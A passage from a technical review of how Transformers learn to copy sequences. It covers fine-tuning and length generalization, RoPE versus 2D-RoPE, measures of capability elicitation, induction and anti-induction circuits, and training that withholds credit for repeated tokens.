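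Some tasks that look easy in a prompt are therefore hard to extend to longer inputs, and the reverse:

| Task | Prompted Llama and Qwen, 10 to 50 tokens | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 101 to 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unique retrieval and copying, forward | Fairly accurate | Perfect |
| Unique retrieval and copying, backward | Less accurate than forward | Perfect |
| Retrieval from the first occurrence | Poor | Perfect |
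| Retrieval from the last occurrence | Poor | Loses accuracy |
| Non-unique copying, forward | Nearly perfect | Loses accuracy |
| Non-unique copying, backward | Less accurate than forward | Loses accuracy |

The benefit of fine-tuning is clearest in retrieval from the first occurrence. Prompted models did this badly, but the fine-tuned model did it perfectly on inputs up to twice the training length.

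The two columns also differ in model and input length, so they don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The prompted models are Llama and Qwen, which use RoPE, while the fine-tuned model is GPT-2, an older model with learned absolute positions. A direct comparison would require prompting GPT-2 on all ten tasks at 101 to 200 tokens before fine-tuning it, or fine-tuning one of the Llama models. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned only one model because of limited computing resources, so the pattern might differ at other sizes or with other position encodings.

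Fine-tuning removes the direction gap, so the gap can't be a fixed limit of the architecture, at least in GPT-2 at these lengths. The cause of the accuracy loss on the other four tasks is less clear. The loss is consistent with the theory and with the results from the small models, but a different training set or a longer run might have reduced it.

### RoPE and 2D-RoPE after fine-tuning

Wen and colleagues varied the positional encoding and kept the task the same. They pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether they used RoPE or 2D-RoPE, which numbers tokens by row and column. A third version, called hybrid here, alternated between the two encodings from layer to layer. They then fine-tuned each model on 200,000 imbalanced binary strings.

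The table shows the percentage of imbalanced strings that each model copied exactly, by source length. The last column gives the average score on eight tests of general knowledge and language understanding after fine-tuning.

| Encoding | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 350M | 7B | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.4 |
| 2D-RoPE | 350M | 7B | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 | 40.4 |
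| RoPE | 730M | 15B | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| 2D-RoPE | 730M | 15B | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 45.2 |
| RoPE | 730M | 100B | 99.6 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| 2D-RoPE | 730M | 100B | 100.0 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 15.8 | 46.2 |
| RoPE | 1.4B | 28B | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.9 |
| Hybrid | 1.4B | 28B | 100.0 | 73.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 47.2 |
| 2D-RoPE | 1.4B | 28B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 | 46.8 |

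At the longest training length, 1K, the encodings hardly differ. At 2K, the largest RoPE model copies about a quarter of the strings and the largest 2D-RoPE model copies all of them. At 4K, every RoPE model fails completely. The general test scores are similar, so 2D-RoPE's advantage in copying did not come with a large loss elsewhere.

More pretraining also helped the 2D-RoPE model. At 730 million parameters, increasing the pretraining text from 15 to 100 billion tokens raised its accuracy at 4K from 12.8% to 72.8%, while the RoPE model stayed at zero. Model size had a less consistent effect, since the 350-million-parameter 2D-RoPE model did better at 4K than the 730-million-parameter one with standard pretraining. Without results from several seeds, we can't tell whether this reversal is due to chance.

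RoPE also failed at lengths within the training range. In Wen and colleagues' main results, the largest RoPE model scored 21.6% on recursive-flip strings at 1K, compared with 100% for the largest 2D-RoPE model. The same RoPE model copied 99.6% of imbalanced strings at that length, so the rule it had learned depended on the kind of string.

The small RoPE models they trained from scratch on strings of up to 100 tokens had copied recursive-flip strings almost perfectly. One difference is that a recursive-flip string of 100 tokens contains a repeated stretch of at least 36 tokens, while one of 1,000 tokens contains one of at least 488. Matching local context is much less useful in the longer string.

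The exact recursive-flip figures are uncertain, because the paper gives different ones in an appendix for the same models and learning rate:

| 1.4B model, recursive-flip strings | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, main results | 21.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE, appendix | 15.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2D-RoPE, main results | 100.0 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 87.3 |
| 2D-RoPE, appendix | 66.0 | 54.4 | 26.6 | 1.8 |

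The appendix repeats the main results for the 1.4-billion-parameter models but lists them under the 350-million-parameter models, with a lower learning rate. The rows for the other two sizes with standard pretraining also appear under different sizes, so one of the tables probably assigns results to the wrong models. In both versions, 2D-RoPE is far ahead at 1K and the figures for imbalanced strings match, but it is unclear how well the largest model copies recursive-flip strings at 8K.

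### Effects of the learning rate

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned every model at three learning rates and chose one for the main results. The learning rate had a large effect on length generalization. At 8K, the largest 2D-RoPE model copied 14.6% of imbalanced strings with the lowest rate, 61.8% with the chosen one and 99.0% with the highest. The largest RoPE model copied none at 4K with any of the three rates, so the choice among them doesn't explain its failure.

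Higher learning rates can also damage other abilities (catastrophic forgetting). At the highest rate, the largest RoPE model averaged 36.8% on the general tests, compared with 45.9% at the chosen rate. The 2D-RoPE model averaged 45.9%, compared with 46.8% at the chosen rate. A fine-tuning study should therefore test ordinary language abilities before and after training.

The researchers chose the rate that gave the best balance on the same tests they reported. A separate validation set would have been safer, but they used the same rate for every model, which limits how much this choice could favor any one encoding.

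### Qwen3-8B and lists of measurements

Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model with RoPE, on the same imbalanced strings, but it still failed to copy reliably. Greater size and much more pretraining were therefore not enough to solve the problem with this training set. The comparison with the 2D-RoPE models is less controlled because Qwen3-8B also differs from them in pretraining data and tokenizer.

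Another experiment fine-tuned 350-million-parameter models to rewrite lists of measurements in Python format. The 2D-RoPE model copied lists perfectly at up to three times the training length. The hybrid model reached a similar length but was less accurate, and the RoPE model generalized only slightly to longer lists. The advantage of 2D-RoPE therefore extends beyond binary strings to at least one other task in which the output keeps the order of the source.

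### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies find that fine-tuning can make a standard Transformer copy almost perfectly at the training lengths without teaching it a rule that works on longer sources with repeated tokens. Together, the studies cover learned absolute positions and RoPE, alphabets of two symbols and of many, and training sources of about 50 to 1,000 tokens.

Veitsman and colleagues varied the task while using the same GPT-2, and their results show that it can extend some rules to longer inputs but not others. Wen and colleagues changed the positional encoding instead, and showed that not every kind of Transformer fails on repeated tokens when given the same task. This doesn't contradict the C-RASP[pos] predictions, which don't cover 2D-RoPE.

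Wen and colleagues did not test backward copying, where 2D-RoPE should help much less. Suppose source token *j* is in column *j* of one row, and the model has written *k* tokens in the next row. In forward copying, the next token is always one column to the right. In backward copying of a source of length *L*, the model needs column *L* − *k*, and the offset is

$$(L - k) - k = L - 2k$$

This changes at every step and with every source length. Fine-tuning largely removed the gap between forward and backward copying in GPT-2. But if 2D-RoPE's advantage comes from a fixed offset, fine-tuning should leave a gap on repetitive strings. Fine-tuning Wen and colleagues' models on the ten tasks would test this prediction.

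### A new rule or an existing ability?

Neither study shows whether fine-tuning created the ability to copy backward. Veitsman and colleagues describe the gap as a sign of a latent ability that is hard to elicit, but they also write that fine-tuning works by teaching the model its missing capacities. The prompted models sometimes copied backward, which suggests they already had at least part of the ability. However, training on tens of thousands of examples, repeated 15 times, could either bring out an existing rule or teach a new one.

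The training method doesn't settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making a model more reliably produce behaviour it could already produce, and argues that a performance gain alone doesn't show whether the model has gained a new capability.

Comparing the pretrained model with the same architecture trained from scratch only partly shows what the pretrained model already knew. If the pretrained model learns much faster, it may have known the whole rule, or it may have had useful components that it still needed to combine. For example, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM-360M, a small open language model, to add numbers written in reverse, a task on which its prompted accuracy was near zero. Models fine-tuned from later pretraining checkpoints generalized better to longer numbers. Pretraining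 had evidently provided something useful, but this doesn't mean that the model could already add in this format.

A better control limits how much the model can learn during fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called excess description length. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on the answer to example *i* just before it trains on that example, and let $L_{\text{test}}$ be the final model's average loss on new examples. For *n* training examples,

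$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

With losses in bits, this estimates how much information the model has absorbed that also helps on new examples. Suppose two models both end with a test loss of zero. The first has a loss of 30 bits on each of the first 10 examples and zero afterwards, so it has absorbed 300 bits. The second has a loss of 30 bits on each of the first 5,000 examples and zero afterwards, so it has absorbed 150,000 bits and had far more to learn, although both reach the same final accuracy.

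Only the first pass through the data counts towards the sum, so the experimenter has to record the losses before each update. The measure also depends on the optimiser and learning rate, which should stay the same across tasks. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only answer tokens, because a model quickly learns the output format, and learning the format can hide how it learns the task.

Results from other tasks suggest that the difference can be large. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits the number of trained parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands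 to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

A low threshold is hard to interpret without a comparison task. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trained only a fraction of the parameters in a small add-on to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Training 5% of the add-on's parameters was enough to make the model express emotional distress, a behaviour it was known to have. Answering English questions in Greek and adding references to birds both required at least 25%. But Gemma can presumably write Greek already, so the higher threshold may reflect how unusual the behaviour is rather than whether the model can do it.

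For backward copying, suitable comparison tasks would use the same strings and format. Forward copying is an ability that the pretrained model already has. A task that it has to learn could replace every letter with another according to a secret random table. For 26 letters, there are 26! possible tables, so the model must absorb about

$$\log_2(26!) \approx 88 \text{ bits}$$

to know the whole table. Pretraining can't have supplied this information. An even harder comparison could combine the secret table with backward copying.

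The experimenter would then fine-tune copies of the same model on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples of each task, and repeat the series with only 100 trainable parameters. If backward copying improves almost as quickly as forward copying, on both short and long sources, the model probably already had most of the rule. Fine-tuning probably taught the model a substantial part of the rule if backward copying needs at least as much training as the secret table.

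Fine-tuning on a handful of sources of four or five tokens can teach the model the format and the requested direction, but it gives little practice in copying 50 tokens backward. If the model can do so afterwards, most of the ability must have come from pretraining. Cai and colleagues saw something similar for forward copying. Their fine-tuned SmolLM-360M copied sequences well beyond the training length, while small models trained from scratch only on copying did not. The two kinds of model also differed in size, so the comparison should be repeated with the same architecture.

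## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Fine-tuning GPT-2 largely removed its gap between forward and backward copying, but accuracy doesn't show what changed inside the model. There are at least four possibilities, and each predicts something different:

| Change | What an experimenter should see |
|---|---|
| Existing heads grow stronger | The heads that matter after fine-tuning already did the same job, less well, in the pretrained model |
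| New heads form | Heads that scored near chance before fine-tuning become necessary |
| The work moves to other layers | Disabling one layer's heads hurts less than before, and disabling another's hurts more |
| Only the input and output mappings adapt | The fine-tuned model still works with its original attention and feed-forward layers put back |

These changes can occur together. A model might strengthen old heads in one layer and add a few new ones in the next.

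### The anti-induction circuit

Copying backward by content needs a different circuit from copying forward. Suppose the source is d b a c and the model has already written c and a. The next letter should be b. After the previous-token head has done its work, the positions hold the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | b | a | c | # | c | a |
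| Mark (preceding token) | none | d | b | a | c | # | c |

At position 7, the anti-induction head builds its query from the current token, a, and compares it with the tokens at earlier positions. It finds a at position 3 and copies the mark there, which is b. Compared with an induction head, the token and the mark swap roles:

| Head | Compares the current token with | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | the mark, $t_{j-1}$ | the token, $t_j$ |
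| Anti-induction | the token, $t_j$ | the mark, $t_{j-1}$ |

The previous-token head's output therefore affects the later head's keys in the induction circuit and its values in the anti-induction circuit.

The anti-induction head has an extra difficulty because position 7 also holds an a, so the query matches its own position, where the mark is c. The head therefore has to favour the earlier occurrence, for example by using position. However, matching its own position helps the head produce the first letter. The separator has no earlier match, and its own mark is c, which is the correct start of the backward copy.

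### Which heads grow stronger

Veitsman and colleagues suspected that pretrained models copy backward less well because their anti-induction heads are rarer and weaker. To test this, they gave pretrained and fine-tuned models 100 random strings of lowercase letters, with sources of 3 to 10 letters. They measured each head's average attention from the output letters to the next source letter (induction) or to the same letter in the source (anti-induction). They then compared the top 10% of heads.

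Fine-tuning on forward copying strengthened the induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. This fits the paper's explanation, but the size of the increase is hard to interpret because the pretrained models' prompts included ten worked examples before each string and the fine-tuned models' prompts included none. If each example has ten different letters, each letter of the alphabet occurs in nearly four examples on average. A pretrained head may also attend to those occurrences, which would lower its score. Testing both models with the same prompts would avoid this problem.

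In forward copying, the attention score also can't separate matching from positional alignment. The removal experiment is more informative here.

### Removing a circuit without removing a head

Instead of switching off whole heads, Veitsman and colleagues used path patching, which replaces the information passing along one connection and leaves the rest of the model alone. In the forward copy of d b a c, the output letter a has to find the source letter c. They prevented this in two runs:

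1. In the first run, every head at the source letter c reads a zero vector in place of the value at a, so c doesn't receive the mark a. The program saves the resulting keys and values at c.
2. In the second run, the model works normally, except that when the output letter a looks at the source letter c, it sees the saved key. No head can now recognise c as the letter that followed a.

They did this for every pair of neighbouring source letters. To remove the anti-induction circuit, they replaced a value in the second run instead of a key. The output letter c still attends to the c in the source, but the value there no longer includes the mark a.

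| Circuit removed | Forward copying | Backward copying |
|---|---|---|
| Induction, pretrained model | Large loss | Almost no effect |
| Anti-induction, pretrained model | Almost no effect | Large loss |
| Induction, fine-tuned model | Accuracy falls to zero | No effect |
| Anti-induction, fine-tuned model | No effect | Accuracy falls to zero |

General damage can't easily explain these results, because each removal affects only one direction even though the first run is the same for both circuits. The method also cuts the connection in all heads at once, so no other head can perform the match instead.

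The result also implies that the fine-tuned models depend on the identity of the neighbouring letter, at least on sources of up to ten different letters. A head that aligned positions could still find c, because c's own position remains in its key, but accuracy falls to zero. The experiment doesn't cover the sources of 50 to 100 tokens on which fine-tuned GPT-2 generalized, or sources with repeated tokens, on which it failed.

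The pretrained models already relied on the anti-induction circuit to copy backward, so fine-tuning didn't introduce this kind of mechanism. It may still have caused new heads to perform it, but cutting the connection everywhere can't identify them.

Veitsman and colleagues also added up the attention scores in each layer. After fine-tuning, the relevant scores peaked in the top third of the layers. The team suggests that useful heads may move upward, but a layer's total also rises if its existing heads grow stronger while the heads below stay the same. Removing the circuit from one layer at a time, before and after fine-tuning, would show whether the model comes to rely on higher layers.

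### The parts that change most and the parts that matter most

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the parts of a model that change most during fine-tuning are also the parts that matter for the new ability. They fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and English-French translation.

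They measured change by comparing each head's attention weights before and after fine-tuning, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching. This method estimates what would happen if one component received the signal $a_v'$ from a corrupted input instead of the normal signal $a_v$:

$$S_{u \to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L} \cdot (a_v - a_v')\right]\right|$$

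Here $u \to v$ is a connection between two components, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. The gradient $\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}$ shows how sensitive this difference is to the signal $a_v$, so the researchers don't need a separate run for every connection. They kept the 400 connections with the highest scores.

The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important connections. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while attention changes were spread more evenly. Attention also changed more in Llama-3.2-1B, where the average divergence was about 7 to 10, than in the larger Llama-2-7B, where it was 0 to 1.

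To check their ranking, Li and colleagues replaced the signals on the top 400 connections with those from corrupted inputs. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The ranking therefore finds connections that matter more than average, but replacing random ones also does a lot of damage. The comparison of change with importance is also by layer, so it could miss an important head that changed a lot if the other heads in its layer didn't.

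Li and colleagues then used a repeated block of 50 random tokens to look for induction heads, with the same test before and after fine-tuning. Their overlap table gives one count per model and dataset, so it doesn't show how many induction heads fine-tuning added or removed. The counts differ between datasets, although every version of a model started from the same weights. Llama-2-7B has 15 induction heads for the question-answering dataset SQuAD and 49 to 61 for the other five datasets. Part of this difference may come from the cutoff, which adapts to the distribution of scores.

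They compared the induction heads with the attention heads on the top 400 connections and measured overlap as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The highest overlap for any model was 16.66%, for GPT-2 small on CoQA, another question-answering dataset. In that case, 19 of the 24 induction heads were on the top connections, but the percentage was low because those connections involved 109 of the model's 144 heads in total. A random choice of 24 heads would include about 18 of those 109.

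The same calculation for each model's highest overlap gives:

| Model and dataset | Induction heads | Important heads | All heads | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, CoQA | 24 | 109 | 144 | 19 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoQA | 62 | 162 | 512 | 13 | 20 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, KDE4 (translation) | 33 | 116 | 336 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 61 | 227 | 1,024 | 12 | 14 |

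Even in these most favourable cases, induction heads are hardly more common among the important heads than expected by chance, so there is no sign that the fine-tuned models relied especially on them for these tasks. This is consistent with the copying results, because classifying a review or translating a sentence requires little literal copying.

In a final experiment, Li and colleagues froze the components important for two tasks and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one of the tasks. Performance on the other task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing any large set of components might have a similar effect, so a comparison with randomly chosen components would be useful.

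### Frozen layers and new embeddings

The fourth possibility, that only the input and output mappings adapt, is easiest to test by freezing everything else. Gonon and colleagues took a two-layer model trained on Gaussian match-and-copy, where the tokens are random vectors, and froze its attention and feed-forward layers. They then replaced the input and output mappings and trained only the new ones on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters.

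Each Omniglot sequence contains two characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters. The model has to give that character's label. The five labels are assigned at random in every sequence, so the model can't memorise which label belongs to which character. The model was trained on 50 kinds of character and tested on 100 others.

The partly frozen model reached 90% accuracy with a third of the computation that the same architecture needed when trained from scratch. It went on to reach 99%, which the model trained from scratch did not achieve in the time allowed. Choosing one of the two labels in the sequence at random would score 50%. The new mappings process each position separately and can't compare characters, so the frozen layers must do the matching. A control with frozen random weights would show how much of this depends on the earlier training.

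The experiment shows that a copying circuit can work on new data without any change to its attention layers, but it doesn't show whether training would change those layers if they weren't frozen. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *What Survives the Reset*. They studied pre-pretraining, a short first phase of training on one body of text before the main training on another. Between the phases, they discarded the tokenizer, the embeddings and the output mapping, and they then trained the whole model in the main phase.

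The models had 12 layers with 12 heads each. The researchers ran the second phase three times from the same body, pretrained on 100 million words of English, with different embeddings, tokenizers and data orders. Induction heads appeared at only four places across the three runs, and three of those places had one in every run. When the runs shared a randomly initialized body instead, induction heads appeared at 12 places, and no two runs had one in common. An existing induction circuit therefore tends to stay in the same place, even when every token has a new embedding.

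To test whether the circuit also caused the benefit of the first phase, Fittschen and colleagues moved parts of the pretrained body, called the donor, into a random model. They also did the reverse, replacing parts of the donor with random weights. They then trained each model on 30 million words and measured how much of the donor's advantage over a random start remained:

| Components | Moved into a random model | Replaced in the donor |
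|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| Two previous-token and four induction heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and these six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

The first layer matters because its feed-forward network adds the same vector at every position. The six previous-token heads use this vector to attend based on distance alone, and they contribute little without it.

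The researchers also built the circuit by hand, using measurements from the donor but none of its weights. This version gave 102% of the donor's advantage, so the benefit at this stage came from the circuit's function and not from hidden knowledge of English. The advantage faded with further training. After 10 million words, the best English donors had reduced perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by 45%, but after 300 million words the difference was no larger than the noise. By then, the models that started from random weights had formed their own induction circuits.

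### The case for reuse

The idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has goes back to two earlier studies. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with small models whose abilities they knew. One model had learned to count the a's in a string. They fine-tuned it to count b's in strings that always had one more b than a's, so it could solve the new task by counting a's and adding one.

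After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, the model seemed to have lost the ability to count a's, but deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of it. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small change like the one fine-tuning added here. When retrained on the original task, the model also regained the ability faster than a comparable model learned it for the first time. A higher learning rate preserved the old mechanism less well. In a model whose attention the researchers could read directly, the attention pattern changed only when the learning rate was high and the shortcut was absent from the data.

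*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied a larger model, Llama-7B, on a retrieval task. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, and the model has to say what one of them contains. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, although the training data included no box problems.

The researchers identified 72 attention heads that could do the task alone in the original model. They kept these heads in two arithmetic-tuned models and replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages. The 72 heads reached 72% and 73% accuracy, or 88% and 89% of the full models' accuracy. They also had the same functions as before, passing along the position of the right object and then fetching the object. The pretrained model therefore already had a way to retrieve by position for this task.

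Those percentages overstate how completely the fine-tuned models reuse the original circuit. The original heads alone account for only 6 or 7 points of the 16-point improvement. Fine-tuning kept the old mechanism but brought many more heads into it. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in the fine-tuned models, they found 175 heads, including most of the original ones.

The researchers also copied head outputs from the fine-tuned models into the original model. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise the original model's performance to the level of the fine-tuned models. This is strong evidence that the original and fine-tuned models represent the information in compatible ways.

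More recent work supports reuse in some settings. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) finds that the heads that respond to an answer suggested in the prompt already attended to it before the model's later training. In the base models, though, the study only compared attention and didn't intervene on single heads.

Other studies find new specialized heads after fine-tuning. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) trained models on mathematics with explicit reasoning and found heads that had a negligible effect in the base model but became critical after training. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on example answers produced a small group of highly important heads, while reinforcement learning spread the change over many heads. At its best performance on the new task, the reinforcement-learning model kept 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit than the other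 model did.

There is good evidence that fine-tuned models reuse pretrained circuits for copying. Pretrained models already use induction and anti-induction, and fine-tuned models depend on them completely. The evidence for reuse of individual heads is much weaker, and there is hardly any for positional alignment. Nobody has shown that a pretrained model contains a general method of copying by position that fine-tuning only needs to strengthen.

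### How spare heads can mislead

A head can become critical for copying after fine-tuning even if fine-tuning didn't change it. Suppose heads A and B both retrieve the right token in the pretrained model. Removing A has no effect because B still retrieves the token. If fine-tuning then weakens B but leaves A unchanged, removing A makes copying fail, so A looks like a head that fine-tuning created.

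The opposite mistake can happen if fine-tuning adds a head C that duplicates A. Removing A then has less effect than before, and the old mechanism appears to have been replaced. Experimenters can guard against both mistakes by removing progressively larger sets of heads from both models. Prakash and colleagues used a related test to shorten their list from 90 heads to 72. They measured each head's contribution after removing a selected group of other heads, which reveals heads that normally have a substitute.

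In the results from Fittschen and colleagues, the first layer and the six heads together give far more of the advantage than the sum of what each gives alone. Replacing the six heads in the donor still leaves more than half of the advantage. The heads may still matter, though, because the model trains for another 30 million words after the replacement, and with the first layer intact it may be able to rebuild them.

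The method used to remove a component also affects the result. When Fittschen and colleagues set the output of the first layer's feed-forward network to zero, one head's previous-token score fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average instead, the score was 1.00. The head depends only on the constant part of the output, so the first result would wrongly suggest that the network provides information about which token to attend to.

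Lists of heads also change during ordinary pretraining. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compared the first induction heads to appear in three models with those at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads on either list were on both, which for two lists of ten would mean five shared heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found a similar change in the heads that make a verb agree with its subject. In a model with a billion parameters, two heads in layer 15 were the most important at first, but a head in layer 13 later overtook them. Such changes often continued after the model's behaviour had stabilised.

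Finding different components doesn't necessarily mean the mechanism is different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched for the copying circuit separately with common and rare words and found different sets of components. But the sets shared a core, where heads with the induction pattern were concentrated. In the largest model, all 25 of these heads were in the core.

A study of fine-tuning needs a baseline for how much the list of leading heads would change without training on the copying task. One way to get it is to train a second copy of the pretrained model on ordinary text, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate. If the list changes as much in this copy as in the one fine-tuned on copying, the change has little to do with the task.

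For backward copying, the most direct test would be to copy activations between models, as Prakash and colleagues did. An experimenter would run the pretrained and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same input and replace the outputs of the pretrained model's anti-induction heads with those from the fine-tuned model. If the pretrained model then copies backward as well as the fine-tuned one, the improvement lies in these heads, and the rest of the pretrained model could already use their outputs. If it doesn't, fine-tuning must have changed something else that backward copying depends on.

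## Judging claims about algorithmic reasoning from copying results

We need a definition of algorithmic reasoning that a model can fail to meet before we can conclude that a model that copies long strings can reason algorithmically, or that one that miscopies them can't. Algorithmic reasoning here means applying a procedure correctly to new inputs, longer inputs and new combinations of steps. A model that has memorised its training examples fails on new inputs, one that looks back a fixed distance fails on longer inputs, and one that has learned each step separately may still fail to combine them.

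### What copying exercises and what it leaves out

Copying involves some parts of a typical procedure but not others:

| Part of a procedure | Example | Does copying test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Find the letter after b in "d b a c" | Yes |
| Alignment | Keep the right place in "a b a c" | Yes, if tokens repeat |
| Stopping | End after the fourth a in "a a a a" | Yes |
| Choosing a step | Copy forward if the first letter is a vowel, otherwise backward | No |
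| Storing a result | Turn "3 1 4" into the running totals "3 4 8" | No |
| Composing steps | Reverse "d b a c", then replace each letter with the next in the alphabet, giving "d b c e" | No |

A copying model repeats one step until the source ends. It has to keep its place, but it never computes a value that a later step needs. In the running total, the model needs the 4 it has just computed to get the 8.

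Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, built a task that combines copying with some parts of algorithmic reasoning that copying alone does not test. Suppose B is always A plus 1, and C is always B plus 2. The training texts contain A with B, or B with C, mixed with unrelated letters, but never the whole chain. The test prompt gives a complete example, A=100, B=101, C=103, and then starts a new one with A=105. The model should continue with B=106 and C=108.

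In one experiment, the fragments had at most three letters and the test chains had five. A Transformer with two layers and two heads per layer completed every chain correctly. A model with one layer and one head completed only 2%. It always computed the right value when the chain so far was correct, but it couldn't reproduce the order of the letters. Yin and Wang found that induction heads copy this order from the worked example, while other attention retrieves the value needed for the next sum. Completing these chains therefore required both copying and a separate ability to compute values.

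This is good evidence that the models can combine steps in new ways, but only when the prompt includes a worked example. Without one, they almost never produced the right order, so they weren't choosing the steps themselves. They may also have memorised the individual sums, because each letter takes its values from a fixed set. Success also depended on the fragments covering at least about 30% of the full chain.

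### Training without credit for repeated phrases

If broader abilities develop from copying, a model trained less on copying should also be worse at other tasks. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a training method called HAPAX, which leaves a token out of the loss if it and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context. In "d b a c d b a c", the second b, a and c are left out, but the second d is kept because no earlier c was followed by d. The tokens left out of the loss remain in the model's input.

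The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one with ordinary training and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% lower. A control model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, completed 93.5% of the random sequences correctly after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The drop in copying accuracy therefore came from which tokens HAPAX excluded, not how many.

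The models then had to infer a task from five examples in the prompt. In the 34 "abstractive" tasks, the answer does not appear in the question, as when "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should be completed with "Cairo". The models' accuracies differed significantly on 22 of these tasks, and the HAPAX model was more accurate on 13 of those. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 19.5% for HAPAX and 20.6% for the ordinary model.

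Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples. The researchers therefore repeated the test with examples that never had the same answer as the question:

| Tasks (number) | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character rules (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
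| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence classification (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With the answer excluded, HAPAX was ahead on 26 of the 28 tasks with a significant difference. But this test is biased against copying, because any answer copied from the examples is wrong, whereas ordinary prompts reward such copying. One task asks which of four instruments a musician plays. The ordinary model scored 23.9% on ordinary prompts, about what a random choice among four would give, and 0.0% when the examples excluded the right answer. HAPAX scored 1.4% on ordinary prompts and 3.5% on the altered ones, so neither model could really do the task.

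The word-form and translation tasks give a fairer comparison, because their scores hardly depend on whether the examples exclude the answer. Eight of these tasks showed a significant difference, and HAPAX scored higher on all eight. For instance, it formed the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model. Weaker copying didn't prevent this kind of learning.

However, among tasks whose answer is in the prompt, HAPAX did worse on all but one of those with a significant difference. Accuracy at picking the first of five listed words, for example, fell from 95.6% to 17.1%. A model may therefore fail at a procedure because it can't copy out the result, even if it could do the rest.

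HAPAX weakened copying but did not eliminate it, so the experiment can't show that the other abilities need no copying at all. A stricter version that also excluded repeats of similar tokens cut random repetition by 89%, and average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%. But this version excluded more than half of all tokens, so the model also lost a lot of useful training. The main comparison rests on one run per method, although two further seeds and a pair of larger models showed similar trends.

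The tasks are the main limitation for claims about algorithms. The eight "character rules" include capitalising a word and counting its letters. Each is a single short rule, and none requires the model to store a result and use it later.

Şahin and colleagues also describe a failed attempt in which they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still copied random sequences by reading the information from a neighbouring position. A low prefix-matching score therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost the ability to copy.

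### Adding copying practice to pretraining

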